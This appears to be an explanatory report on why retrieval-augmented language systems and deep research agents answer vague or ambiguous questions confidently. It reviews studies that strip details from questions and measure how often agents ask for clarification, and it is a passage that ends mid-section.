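# Why retrieval systems answer vague questions confidently, and how to test whether they ask or decline

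## How a retrieval system answers, and what a vague question leaves out

A retrieval system is a language model that receives documents from a search before it answers a question. This technique is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Organisations use it when the answers are in material that was not in the model's training data or has changed since training, such as staff handbooks, product manuals, court judgments and hospital records. The answers often include citations that readers can check, and they tend to be good when the question is precise. When the question leaves out a detail or can be read in several ways, the answer is often wrong for the person who asked, but it reads like a correct one.

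### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its name and its basic shape. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A neural network called an encoder turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. A second encoder did the same for the incoming question, and the search returned the five or ten passages whose vectors matched it best. The system joined each passage to the question, passed the pair to a generator (the language model that writes the answer), and weighted the results by how well each passage had matched. In one of their two versions the whole design fits on a line:

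p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top passages z

Here x is the question as typed, z is a passage, and y is the answer. The two factors represent which passages are relevant and which answer follows from them, but neither represents what the user meant by x.

Later systems have more parts. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes an indexing stage, in which the system splits documents into chunks and stores a vector for each, and a query stage, in which it fetches the chunks closest to the question. Systems commonly measure closeness by cosine similarity, sim(q, p) = q·p / (‖q‖‖p‖), which is highest when the question's vector q and the passage's vector p point the same way (*A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations*, 2026).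 In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline to mirror industrial practice, in which another language model then reranks the fetched chunks and the generator writes its answer from the top few.

Query rewriting is the step that comes closest to dealing with meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists several forms of it: rephrasing the question for clarity, splitting it into sub-questions, adding related terms, and drafting a hypothetical answer to search for similar text. In a teaching assistant that Barnett and colleagues built at Deakin University, a rewriter used the earlier conversation to work out what a student meant by "Explain this concept further." In that case, the missing detail was already in the chat. When it isn't, the rewriter can only leave the gap or fill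 it with a guess, and the standard steps don't include asking the user, though designers can add that step.

Ranking by similarity also places some passages above others however vague the question is, and the top few go to the model unless the designers have set a minimum score. Those passages may well favour one reading of the question. Most retrievers turn a question into a single vector, and if the documents for its different readings sit in different regions of the vector space, that one vector has to represent them all. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes the result as a vector pushed towards the midpoint of the clusters. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Embeddings*, tested four retrievers on questions with several valid answers, and all four did worse the further apart the documents for those answers were.

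*Diversify-verify-adapt* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured how often one search covers every reading of an ambiguous question. In the collection it tested, the retrieved passages contained the answers to all the listed readings for 34.6 per cent of questions, to some of them for 49.7 per cent, and to none for 15.7 per cent. The check matched strings, so it would have counted a correct answer in different words as missing, and the true coverage may be somewhat higher. Even so, for about half of these questions, the generator had passages that supported some readings but not the others.

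### Three causes of a wrong answer

A retrieval system can fail because the search missed the right document. Leung and colleagues describe a question about the financing of two companies, for which every top-ranked chunk concerned only one of them. It can also fail because the model misread a good document. In another of their cases, a question asked for the sentences of two defendants. The system correctly gave one man's sentence as four years, but for the other it reported a right to appeal within 30 days instead of his five-year sentence. Engineers treat these failures separately because the first requires fixing the index or the search, and the second requires fixing the prompt or the model. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) bases its failure analysis on this distinction, using the terms retrieval failure and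 generation failure.

The remaining cause is that the user left something out. *ASK* (Sahay, Tekumalla and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon paper on troubleshooting chatbots, gives the example query "earphones have issue connecting". The top results discuss wireless connections, but the user's earphones are wired. Those passages may be accurate, and so may a faithful summary of them, but neither helps the user. A better index would not have helped much, because the user hadn't said that the earphones were wired.

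Lists of RAG errors tend to omit this case. Leung and colleagues distinguish sixteen error types, but none covers what the user left out, which is reasonable, since they set out to classify errors arising inside the system. Their one remark on ambiguity is that a model should abstain when the query is ambiguous. Barnett and colleagues come closer with "incorrect specificity", which they say can occur when users are unsure how to ask and are too general. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) counts "overly vague queries" as an error, but the term refers to search queries that the system wrote for itself after flawed reasoning. An engineer who sorts failures by lists like these will probably classify the earphones example as bad retrieval and tune the retriever.

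There is direct evidence that missing details can by themselves make answers worse. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) took underspecified questions from standard benchmarks, had one model add the missing details, and had another answer both versions from memory, without search. GPT-4o's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 34.6 to 51.8 per cent on questions from the HotpotQA benchmark. The rewriting model could see the reference answers, so this gain is an upper limit on how much clearer questions could help. On one benchmark of quiz questions, which usually include enough detail already, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored slightly lower after the rewrite.

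### Ambiguous, underspecified and unanswerable questions

An *ambiguous* query has two or more plausible readings with different answers. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one.

An *underspecified* query leaves out a detail that the right answer depends on. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle give the example "Ok Google, what's the capital?"

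An *unanswerable* query has no answer in the available documents and knowledge, however clearly the user puts it. Leung and colleagues asked their system which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on. The documents did not include the answer, but some irrelevant passages mentioned New York, and the system answered that it was the New York Stock Exchange.

Many questions are both ambiguous and underspecified, and researchers distinguish the two terms differently. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle call both kinds "underspecified", including a question about "the Giants" that could mean a football or a baseball team. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, separate them. They call a request ambiguous when it is unclear which problem the user is posing, and underspecified when the problem is clear but a fact needed to solve it is missing. *LHAW*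 (2026) uses "underspecification" only for requests that nobody could complete without the missing information. Estimates of how common such questions are therefore depend a good deal on whose definition is used. The classifier that Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle used marked 15.9 per cent of one benchmark and 53.4 per cent of another as underspecified, but it had agreed with existing labels only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

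Huang, Zhang and colleagues argue that ambiguity is usually easier to detect than a missing detail, because the competing readings are in the request, whereas a missing detail leaves no trace in the wording. Users seldom know what the model lacks, and the model can assume a value without telling them. That seems right for a model working from the question alone, but a retrieval system can also check the documents, which may show that the answer varies. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) use this in *CondAmbigQA*. They search first, then use the passages to identify the conditions under which each answer holds. Their example is "Who was the king of England in 1688?", which has one answer before the Glorious Revolution and another after it.

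### A constructed example: days of leave

In this invented example, a company's staff handbook gives employees 28 days of leave in London, 30 in Berlin and 20 in Boston. Of the people who query the company's retrieval system, 50 per cent work in London, 30 per cent in Berlin and 20 per cent in Boston. When a question names the city, as in "How many days of leave do I get in Berlin?", the system answers correctly 95 per cent of the time for each city. The other 5 per cent are ordinary search or reading errors.

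Now someone asks "How many days of leave do I get?" The system gives the London figure, 28 days. Half of the askers work in London, so the answer is right for 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5 per cent of all askers (assuming an error never happens to match the asker's own figure). Every reply correctly cites a real handbook passage on leave in London. A Boston employee who trusts the answer will plan eight more days of leave than they have.

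The missing city accounts for 50 of the 52.5 percentage points of error, and search and reading account for the other 2.5. Perfect search and reading would therefore raise accuracy only from 47.5 to 50 per cent, while having the user name the city would raise it to 95 per cent. London is also the best single guess. Always answering for Berlin would be right 28.5 per cent of the time, always answering for Boston 19 per cent, and picking a city at random in proportion to its number of staff (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) × 0.95 = 36.1 per cent.

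Whether anyone notices depends on the scoring. An examiner who accepts the correct figure for any of the three cities would score the same replies at 95 per cent. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap on real search questions, which the models answered from memory. Gemini-2.5-Flash was right 59.1 per cent of the time when scored against one reading, chosen at random to stand for what the user meant, and 75.6 per cent when any valid reading counted. The gap is narrower than in the leave example partly because about four in ten of those questions had only one reading.

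Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found that when they removed details from research questions, the answers served the original need less well, but the share of citations that supported their claims did not fall significantly.

When a system guesses without saying so, it is often right, which makes the guess harder to notice. Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model incomplete descriptions of patients, did not let it ask questions, and had it choose among listed options. It chose correctly in 58 to 69 per cent of cases, compared with 86 to 91 per cent when it had the full description.

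### Five possible replies

If the leave question doesn't name a city, a system can reply in five ways. The last column assumes that the model has received the handbook passages for all three cities and that users answer clarifying questions.

| Reply | For the leave question | Askers who end up with their own correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "You get 28 days." | 47.5% |
| Answer under a stated assumption | "Assuming you work in London, you get 28 days." | 47.5%, though the others can see that the figure is not theirs |
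| Answer for each reading | "London 28 days, Berlin 30, Boston 20." | 95% |
| Clarifying question | "Which office do you work in?" | 95%, one turn later |
| Abstention | "I can't give you a figure." | 0% |

Giving the answer for each reading looks best on these numbers because there are only three cities. With forty offices, it becomes a table that the employee has to search. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) varies its reference replies with the number of options: it lists two or three with a short answer for each, lists roughly four to eight without answers, and asks an open question when there are more. A clarifying question adds a turn, and it irritates an employee who named the city two messages ago. Stating the assumption adds five words and helps only readers who notice them.

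Declining to answer is a poor reply here because the handbook contains the answer. It would be appropriate if the employee worked in Madrid, an office the handbook does not cover.

How a system can reply depends on what information the model has. Tang and colleagues make this point about knowledge from training. A model that can answer for only one of the Jungle Book films cannot offer a second reading, though the question is still ambiguous. The same holds for retrieved passages. If the search returns only the London page, the model cannot list the other cities' figures, and it may have no cue to ask for clarification. A system that does ask can still ask the wrong question. In the earphones case, Sahay and colleagues show a model basing its clarifying question on the top results, which are all about wireless problems, for a customer with wired earphones.

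### Two senses of "confident"

In this report, a confident reply is one that shows no sign of doubt, meaning that it contains no hedge, stated assumption, second reading of the question, or question back to the user. "You get 28 days" is confident in this sense. Anyone can check whether a reply is confident from its text alone.

"Confidence" also has a technical sense, the probability that the model assigns to its answer. A language model defines probabilities over possible replies, and a researcher can estimate them roughly by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears. Baan and colleagues do this with ten samples per question. A reply can sound certain even when the model's probabilities are spread over several answers. For example, ten samples for the leave question might split between 28, 30 and 20 days, while the employee sees only one of those figures,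 stated without qualification.

All ten samples might instead give 28. The model's probability for 28 is then close to one, but the figure is still wrong for half of the people who ask. The probability measures how likely the model is to give that answer based on the question and the retrieved passages, and neither includes the employee's city. A system that adds a warning only when its own probability is low would warn users when the samples disagree, but not when they all give the same answer.

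## What happens when details are removed from a research question

The leave example used invented numbers to show the harm from omitting the city. To measure such harm in a real system, researchers can ask it the same question twice, once complete and once with details removed, and grade both answers by how well they answer the complete question. The system, its search tools and the grading stay the same, so a consistent difference between the scores comes from the missing details. Readers can test their own systems the same way.

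Wen and colleagues ran this experiment, which they call UNDERSPEC-DR, in October 2026. They tested deep research agents, which are retrieval systems that run many searches in a row and then write a long report, usually with citations.

### The details that users leave out

To find out what people omit, Wen and colleagues asked participants to put questions from their own research to the public demo of an agent called DR Tulu. Participants rewrote and resubmitted their questions until they were satisfied with the report. The demo does not support follow-up messages, so each attempt had to stand on its own, and the wording added between the first and last attempts is a fair guide to what the first one lacked.

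The first and final queries in 176 such pairs differed in three types of detail. *Scope* limits the question to a scenario, field, period or place. *Technical terms* name a particular thing, such as an algorithm, an organisation or a species. *Preferences* concern the report's format, depth, audience or criteria. The most common type was missing from the first query in 45 per cent of the pairs, and the other two in 37 and 33 per cent. These shares add up to 115 per cent, so some first queries lacked more than one type, though the average was only slightly above one. Participants shared only questions that had failed at first, so the figures can't show how often people ask incomplete ones.

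For the main experiment, a language model removed details from the questions in three existing benchmarks. It first checked which types of detail each question contained, then wrote a stripped version for each type it found. A further prompt produced a fully stripped version, without scope, terms or preferences. Judging by the 176 pairs, the fully stripped version is vaguer than most real first attempts, and the versions that lack a single type of detail are closer to ordinary use.

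The yes-or-no check prevents rewrites when there is nothing to remove, but it can't establish that a removed detail mattered to the answer. *LHAW*, which applies the stripping design to long agent tasks such as software work, tests this by having agents attempt each stripped task. It then classifies the removal as outcome-critical, divergent or benign based on how their attempts end.

The starting questions were about as complete as benchmark questions get. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) drew its questions from survey articles in 75 fields and used a model to discard any that did not stand alone or that experts would answer too differently. Experts then rated about 83 per cent of a sample as explicit or largely explicit. Even so, completeness is a matter of degree. *IntentRL* (2026) describes an agent that questions the user before starting research. Its main tests used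 questions that had been deliberately made vague, but asking first also consistently improved results with the original wording.

### What the answers lose

Wen and colleagues tested three agents, each with at most 15 tool calls per question. DR Tulu (8 billion parameters) and Tongyi DeepResearch (30 billion) are open models trained specifically for deep research. The third was GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, which they ran inside DR Tulu's framework with the same search tools.

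Each ResearchQA question comes with a rubric, a list of about eight points that a good answer should cover, such as a finding, a comparison or a limitation. A language model rates the answer's coverage of each point from 0 to 4, and the score is the share of available marks earned. The model graded answers to stripped questions against the original question's rubric, so even a good report on a neighbouring subject lost marks.

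| Benchmark | Agent | Complete question | Fully stripped | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.294 | 63% |
| | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.610 | 0.215 | 65% |
| | Tongyi | 0.840 | 0.334 | 60% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.477 | 0.308 | 35% |
| | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.524 | 0.377 | 28% |
| | Tongyi | 0.438 | 0.207 | 53% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.457 | 0.258 | 44% |
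| | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.391 | 0.214 | 45% |
| | Tongyi | 0.431 | 0.259 | 40% |

(The relative losses follow from the two scores. For GPT-5.4 on ScholarQA-Bench the paper prints 25.8 per cent, which its own scores don't bear out.)

The DeepResearch Bench losses look milder than those on ResearchQA, but part of the difference comes from the scale. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, have a judge mark each report alongside a reference report on the same task, and then calculate

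score = marks for the report / (marks for the report + marks for the reference)

A score of 0.5 therefore means that the two reports are equally good. DR Tulu's score of 0.457 corresponds to about 84 per cent of the reference's marks, and its score of 0.258 to about 35 per cent, which is a fall of 59 per cent in marks. The same conversion gives falls of 58 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 54 per cent for Tongyi. The conversion is approximate because it uses averages over all the tasks, but it brings the results of the two benchmarks close together.

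Removing only one type of detail lowered scores less. On ResearchQA, scores fell by roughly a fifth to a quarter when scope was removed and by a little over a quarter when technical terms were removed. Both drops were also significant for all three agents on DeepResearch Bench. On ScholarQA-Bench, whose questions concern the scientific literature, only two of the six comparisons were significant.

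Removing preferences lowered scores the least. The best evidence is from DeepResearch Bench, where no agent lost more than 0.016, even though the benchmark scores how well reports follow instructions and so should detect a missing preference. The average drops on ResearchQA were larger, around 0.1, but DR Tulu's was not significant. ResearchQA questions seldom seem to state preferences, so that comparison probably rests on few questions. Wen and colleagues advise users to get the scope and terms right first, which seems sound for reports like these.

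*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of drop on matched questions with short answers. It included two closed commercial agents, whose searches outsiders can't see. Wen and colleagues had excluded such agents. The *InteractComp* annotators paired a little-known thing with a famous one that resembles it, wrote a question using only their shared features, and set the distinguishing features aside as context. One question describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a very fast projectile. It sounds like baseball, but the answer is Hornussen, a Swiss game played with a plastic puck.

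OpenAI's o3 model answered 71.5 per cent of these questions correctly when given the context, but only 8.8 per cent with search alone. When the models could also ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions, the best of 17 answered 13.73 per cent correctly. The two commercial systems also scored low, with OpenAI Deep Research at 6.67 per cent and Doubao Deep Search at 10 per cent. The low scores are partly a result of how the questions were chosen, because the annotators revised any question that two of three test models could answer without help. The scores with context are more informative, because they show that the models could answer most of these questions correctly once they had the facts.

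Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, did the same with newer models and multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese. They blurred one to three steps in each question, for instance by replacing a precise description with one that fits several things. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 81.0 per cent of the clear versions and 40.8 per cent of the blurred ones. Across the five models in this comparison, the gap ranged from 26.8 to 40.2 percentage points, even though every model could ask a simulated user for the missing clue.

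### Well supported, but about something else

Although the rubric scores fell sharply, Wen and colleagues found no significant change in citation precision, the share of cited documents that support what the report cites them for. For GPT-5.4 it went from 70.9 per cent on complete questions to 68.8 per cent on fully stripped ones, and for DR Tulu from 50.5 to 50.9 per cent. DR Tulu also cited a larger share of the documents it had retrieved when the question was fully stripped.

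These figures cover two of the three agents and two of the three benchmarks, leaving out ResearchQA, where the agents lost most. They also exclude claims without citations. Within these limits, removing details did not make the citations measurably worse, though about half of DR Tulu's citations failed to support the text in either condition.

An example from the study shows how both results can be true. The complete question was about the advantages and risks of nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood clot and is breathed in as a mist, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. DR Tulu's report covered bleeding after tonsil surgery, including the care of children and when to operate again, and scored 0.83. The stripped question no longer mentioned tonsils. The new report was mostly about patients who cough up blood from the lungs, with some discussion of nosebleeds and sinus operations,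 and scored 0.42.

A surgeon with a bleeding tonsillectomy patient could check every citation in the second report and find nothing wrong. Citation precision measures whether a sentence matches its source, and a sentence about lung bleeding can match a paper on lung bleeding. The rubric compares the report with the surgeon's question. Neither check can replace the other, and a reader who has only the report and its sources can do only the first. The surgeon knows the question was about tonsils, but may have to read much of a long report to discover that the evidence comes from patients with other conditions.

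Removing some details doesn't lower the score. Another question asked how methotrexate, a drug that dampens the immune system, works in "moderate-to-severe" atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema. When the severity was removed, DR Tulu scored 1.0, as before, and its report still discussed moderate and severe cases, presumably because the literature on methotrexate for eczema is largely about them.

Replacing technical terms with vaguer ones had opposite effects in two further examples. In a question about the nets that *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap worms, replacing the species name with "a fungus" lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.25, and the report included material on the fruiting bodies of quite different fungi. In another question, replacing sodium hydroxide with "a base" and zeolite with "a mineral adsorbent" raised the score from 0.59 to 0.84. That question still mentioned cleaning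 up biogas, and the agent found both substances anyway. The damage therefore depends on whether the agent can work out what the user meant from the remaining words and the literature.

Single scores of this kind are rough. When Yifei and colleagues tested automatic grading, GPT-4.1-mini rated rubric points as completely covered 26.0 per cent of the time and human experts only 12.3 per cent, though the average ratings were close. Wen and colleagues graded these examples with a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but here too the averages are safer to rely on than the scores for any one pair of reports.

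### How often the agents asked

Some of the loss is unavoidable. No agent can recover the name of a species from the words "a fungus", and even a perfect answer to the stripped question would lose marks under the original rubric. But an agent can tell the user that information is missing.

Nothing in the agents' instructions suggested that a question might be incomplete. Adapting an approach from Su and Cardie's work on whether models recognise ambiguity, Wen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to sort the runs into three groups, based on the agents' reasoning and final answers: *Ask* (a clarifying question instead of a report), *Assume* (a report under a stated assumption) and *Unaware* (a report with no sign that the agent had noticed the gap). The researchers also labelled about 192 responses by hand, and their labels agreed very closely with the model's (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement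 by chance, was 0.92).

| Fully stripped questions: Ask / Assume / Unaware, % of runs | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 with tools | Tongyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 0.2 / 12.6 / 87.2 | 18.1 / 7.6 / 74.3 | 1.2 / 6.0 / 92.8 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 / 12.9 / 86.1 | 12.9 / 13.9 / 73.1 | 0.5 / 15.5 / 84.0 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 / 51.0 / 48.0 | 12.6 / 32.6 / 54.7 | 2.0 / 18.0 / 80.0 |

GPT-5.4 returned a clarifying question in 12.6 to 18.1 per cent of runs, and the other two models did so in at most 2 per cent. The difference probably lies in the models themselves. The search tools don't explain it, since GPT-5.4 and DR Tulu used the same ones, and the framework doesn't explain it either. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can think, call a tool, cite or answer. There is no separate action for asking, so the agent has to submit a clarifying question as its answer,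 which GPT-5.4 sometimes did.

Missing scope rarely prompted a clarifying question. When only the scope was removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 1.7 per cent of runs on ResearchQA and never on the other two benchmarks, even though the missing scope lowered its ResearchQA score by about a quarter. When technical terms were obscured, it asked in 9.5 per cent of runs on both ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench. A phrase like "a fungus" is visibly a substitute for a name, whereas a question about tranexamic acid and bleeding seems complete even without its scope. This fits the argument by Huang, Zhang and colleagues that a question's wording doesn't show that a detail is missing.

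The Assume rates on DeepResearch Bench are less encouraging than they look. DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51.0 per cent of fully stripped runs, but also in 37.9 per cent of runs where only a preference was missing, even though removing the preference hardly affected the score. An agent that habitually opens its reports with an assumption would produce similar figures. The rates for complete questions would show whether DR Tulu does this, but Wen and colleagues don't report them.

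The Unaware rates, by contrast, overstate the fault. If an agent explains how methotrexate works in eczema and loses no marks because the word "severe" was removed, it had no need to raise the omission with the user. A fairer measure would count only the Unaware runs whose scores fell sharply, much as *LHAW* separates outcome-critical removals from benign ones. Even allowing generously for harmless removals, though, silence in 74 to 93 per cent of runs is hard to excuse on ResearchQA, where the agents lost more than half their marks on the fully stripped questions.

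In three of the four kinds of stripped question, Assume runs lost more marks than Unaware runs. This seems to count against stating assumptions, but the agents chose when to state one, and Wen and colleagues suggest they may well have done so on the harder questions, where the missing detail was too obvious to overlook. Isolating the effect would require running the same stripped question with and without a stated assumption. The rubric also gives no marks for the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that a surgeon who sees "assuming bleeding from the lungs" in the first line can stop reading if she meant something else.

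Tao and colleagues report a similar comparison. At the blurred steps of their questions, agents that searched repeatedly and then guessed got 51.9 per cent right, while agents that guessed directly got 56.5 per cent. This is probably because agents search again when the candidates are hard to tell apart, not because searching makes them worse at guessing. More searching can't separate the candidates if only the user knows which one is meant. Agents that searched and then asked got 93.4 per cent right. These agents also chose when to ask, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of some 40 points.

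### Do stronger agents lose more?

Wen and colleagues also conclude, from absolute losses in score, that agents better at deep research are more sensitive to missing details. On ResearchQA, Tongyi had the highest score on complete questions and lost 0.506, DR Tulu came second and lost 0.497, and GPT-5.4 came last and lost 0.395. But an agent that starts with a higher score can lose more points. Relative to their scores on complete questions, Tongyi lost 60 per cent, DR Tulu 63 per cent and GPT-5.4 65 per cent, so the losses were nearly equal and their order was reversed. On ScholarQA-Bench, even the absolute losses don't fit the conclusion, because GPT-5.4 had the highest score on complete questions and lost the least.

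A reply that only asks a question covers almost none of the points in a rubric, and the paper does not say whether such replies counted as zeros or were left out of the average. If they counted as zeros, GPT-5.4's 0.215 on stripped ResearchQA questions would combine 18.1 per cent of runs at zero with 81.9 per cent at an average of 0.215 / 0.819 = 0.263. Assuming that it asked on questions of average difficulty, the score for its reports alone would have fallen by about 57 per cent, which would be the smallest loss of the three agents instead of the largest, so the grading would have made the only agent that sometimes asked look worse for asking.

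The comparison by Tao and colleagues doesn't support the claim either. When the questions became ambiguous, the two weakest models lost 62 to 65 per cent of their accuracy, while the three strongest lost 40 to 52 per cent.

It is unclear which agents are stronger. On ResearchQA, Shao and colleagues scored DR Tulu at 75.7 and Tongyi at 66.7, the opposite order from Wen and colleagues. Shao and colleagues also found that GPT-5, an earlier model than GPT-5.4, averaged 51.3 over four benchmarks with DR Tulu's search tools and 65.8 with a different search set-up. GPT-5.4's modest score on complete questions may therefore be due as much to the borrowed search tools as to the model. All three agents' scores fall sharply when details are removed, but the data don't support ranking the agents by the size of the drop.

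### What the searches show

If the user doesn't supply a detail, the agent has to get its search terms from somewhere else. Wen and colleagues checked whether the words in every search appeared in the user's question, the agent's earlier searches or documents it had already retrieved. They attributed the remaining words to the model's own knowledge. As details were removed, the share of words from the user fell significantly, and the share from the model's own knowledge rose in most comparisons. Removing preferences made no significant difference.

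This is partly arithmetic, because a stripped question contains fewer useful words to copy, so the user's share would fall even if the agent searched exactly as before. If the agent reads "a mineral adsorbent" and searches for zeolites, "zeolites" counts as the model's word, though it would have counted as the user's if the question had included it. The measurement therefore doesn't show that the agent changed its behaviour, but it does show that the model guesses the missing term, and everything it retrieves afterwards follows from that guess.

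Removing details also changed how the agents moved from one search to the next. Wen and colleagues described these moves with measures from *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 14.4 million search requests from agents in real use. Going from "nebulised tranexamic acid" to "nebulised tranexamic acid after tonsillectomy in children" is *specialization*, because the new search adds constraints. Going from there to "tranexamic acid for nosebleeds" is *exploration*, a move to another side of the same topic. The other two categories are *generalization*, which drops constraints, and *repetition*. With fully stripped questions, all three agents explored more and specialised less, and their last search was further in meaning from their first.

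The agents also retrieved more new documents at each step but made no more use of them. Ning and colleagues measure this use with the context-driven term adoption rate, which is the share of new search words that also occur in documents the agent has already retrieved. The rate averaged 54 per cent in their logs. With fully stripped questions, it fell significantly for DR Tulu and Tongyi. The measure only matches words, so it can't prove that an agent took a term from a document. But the fall suggests that the agents were following up their findings less and starting afresh more often.

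Wen and colleagues suggest that the scores may be lower because the agents fall back on what they learned in training, which may not match what the user wants. Searching broadly may also be a reasonable response to a broad question. A human researcher who had to write about tranexamic acid and bleeding in general would also look at lungs, noses and surgery in turn. Exploration is normal in some kinds of work, and Ning and colleagues found more of it in sessions that required reasoning than in sessions spent looking up facts. But with a limit of 15 tool calls, every search on nosebleeds leaves one fewer for tonsils, so the surgeon gets a thinner report even if the agent responds sensibly to the stripped question.

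Wen and colleagues propose that a high share of untraced words, or a low adoption rate, could signal that a question is missing something. A system could compute both while it searches, early enough to stop and ask. But the differences they report are averages between two versions of the same question, and a live system receives only one. It would need a threshold, and a complete question phrased in everyday language might cross it too, because the agent would have to supply the technical vocabulary itself.

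## Models that can spot an ambiguous question but answer it anyway

The agents that Wen and colleagues tested mostly wrote their reports without mentioning that the question was incomplete. They may have failed to notice, or they may have noticed and answered anyway. The difference matters for fixing such a system, because telling a model to point out ambiguity helps only if the model can recognise it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked ten models to answer a set of questions and, separately, to judge whether the same questions were ambiguous. They concluded that models often recognise ambiguity but rarely show it in their answers. Their evidence that models rarely show it is strong, but how much the models recognise is less clear.

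### The questions and the models

The questions come from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), a dataset that some papers call AmbigNQ. For each of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When they found several, they rewrote the question for each answer, changing as little as possible. One user had asked when the first Harry Potter film came out. The workers turned this into one question about the London premiere (4 November 2001) and another about the cinema release (16 November). Over half of the development and test questions had more than one answer.

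Few people would call the Harry Potter question ambiguous on first reading. Min and colleagues note that many ambiguities appear only after some research. Two workers given the same question separately often found different ambiguities, and their lists of answers overlapped with an F1 score of only 60.8 per cent. A third worker then checked and merged the lists.

Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions at random, of which the dataset labels 425 unambiguous and 575 ambiguous. The ambiguous questions came with 2,460 rewrites. They tested six OpenAI models (ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1), two of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models and two sizes of Qwen2.5. One appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models instead, so the Claude versions are uncertain. Each model did both tasks with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question.

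### What the models answered and what they judged

Passages made the answers more accurate. The average rose from 54 to 67 per cent on unambiguous questions and from 46 to 55 per cent on ambiguous ones, so the gap between them grew from about 8 points to about 12. The scoring may account for much of this gap. An appendix gives a more lenient score, which the paper describes in one place as accepting an answer that fits any listed reading. On that score the models averaged 56 per cent on ambiguous questions without passages and 66 per cent with them, which is close to their results on unambiguous questions. (The table's caption defines the score differently, as getting any of the rewrites right.)

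In a third step, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, marked each reply as containing an answer, a refusal, a clarifying question or some combination of these. In most conditions, over 95 per cent of replies contained an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked clarifying questions most often, but without passages it asked about as often when the question was unambiguous (5.4 per cent of replies) as when it was ambiguous (4.9 per cent). With passages, these rates fell to 0.5 and 2.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on about 0.3 per cent of the ambiguous questions, with or without passages.

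The judging prompt described the model as an expert at analysing ambiguity, explained what makes a question ambiguous, and required a verdict with reasons. The table compares these verdicts with how the same models behaved when answering, with no passages provided in either task. The fourth column is the average of each model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on unambiguous ones, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

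| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Unambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Average accuracy over both classes | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 61.9% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 62.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 54.6% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 50.8% | 1.9% |

GPT-4.1 called three in four ambiguous questions ambiguous (second column), but when it had to answer them, it asked for clarification on only one in 300 (last column). However, it also called half of the unambiguous questions ambiguous, along with 52 per cent of the rewrites, which the workers had written to have a single answer each. Qwen2.5-14B flagged about seven in ten questions of either kind, so its labels barely distinguish ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. Average accuracy across all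 ten models was 56 per cent.

A fairer measure of recognition is how much more often a model flags ambiguous questions than unambiguous ones. That difference is about 24 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-14B. The corresponding difference in how often a model asks a clarifying question is only 2.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.3 for GPT-4.1. So these two models do show a gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it, though it is about a third of the size that the raw figures suggest. Qwen2.5-14B hardly recognized ambiguity in the first place.

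### Whether passages hide the ambiguity

When given passages, eight of the ten models got better at judging unambiguous questions, but six got worse at spotting ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie take this to mean that passages act mainly as a cue that the question is answerable. They argue that if the models were reasoning about the text, passages would help them find the competing readings.

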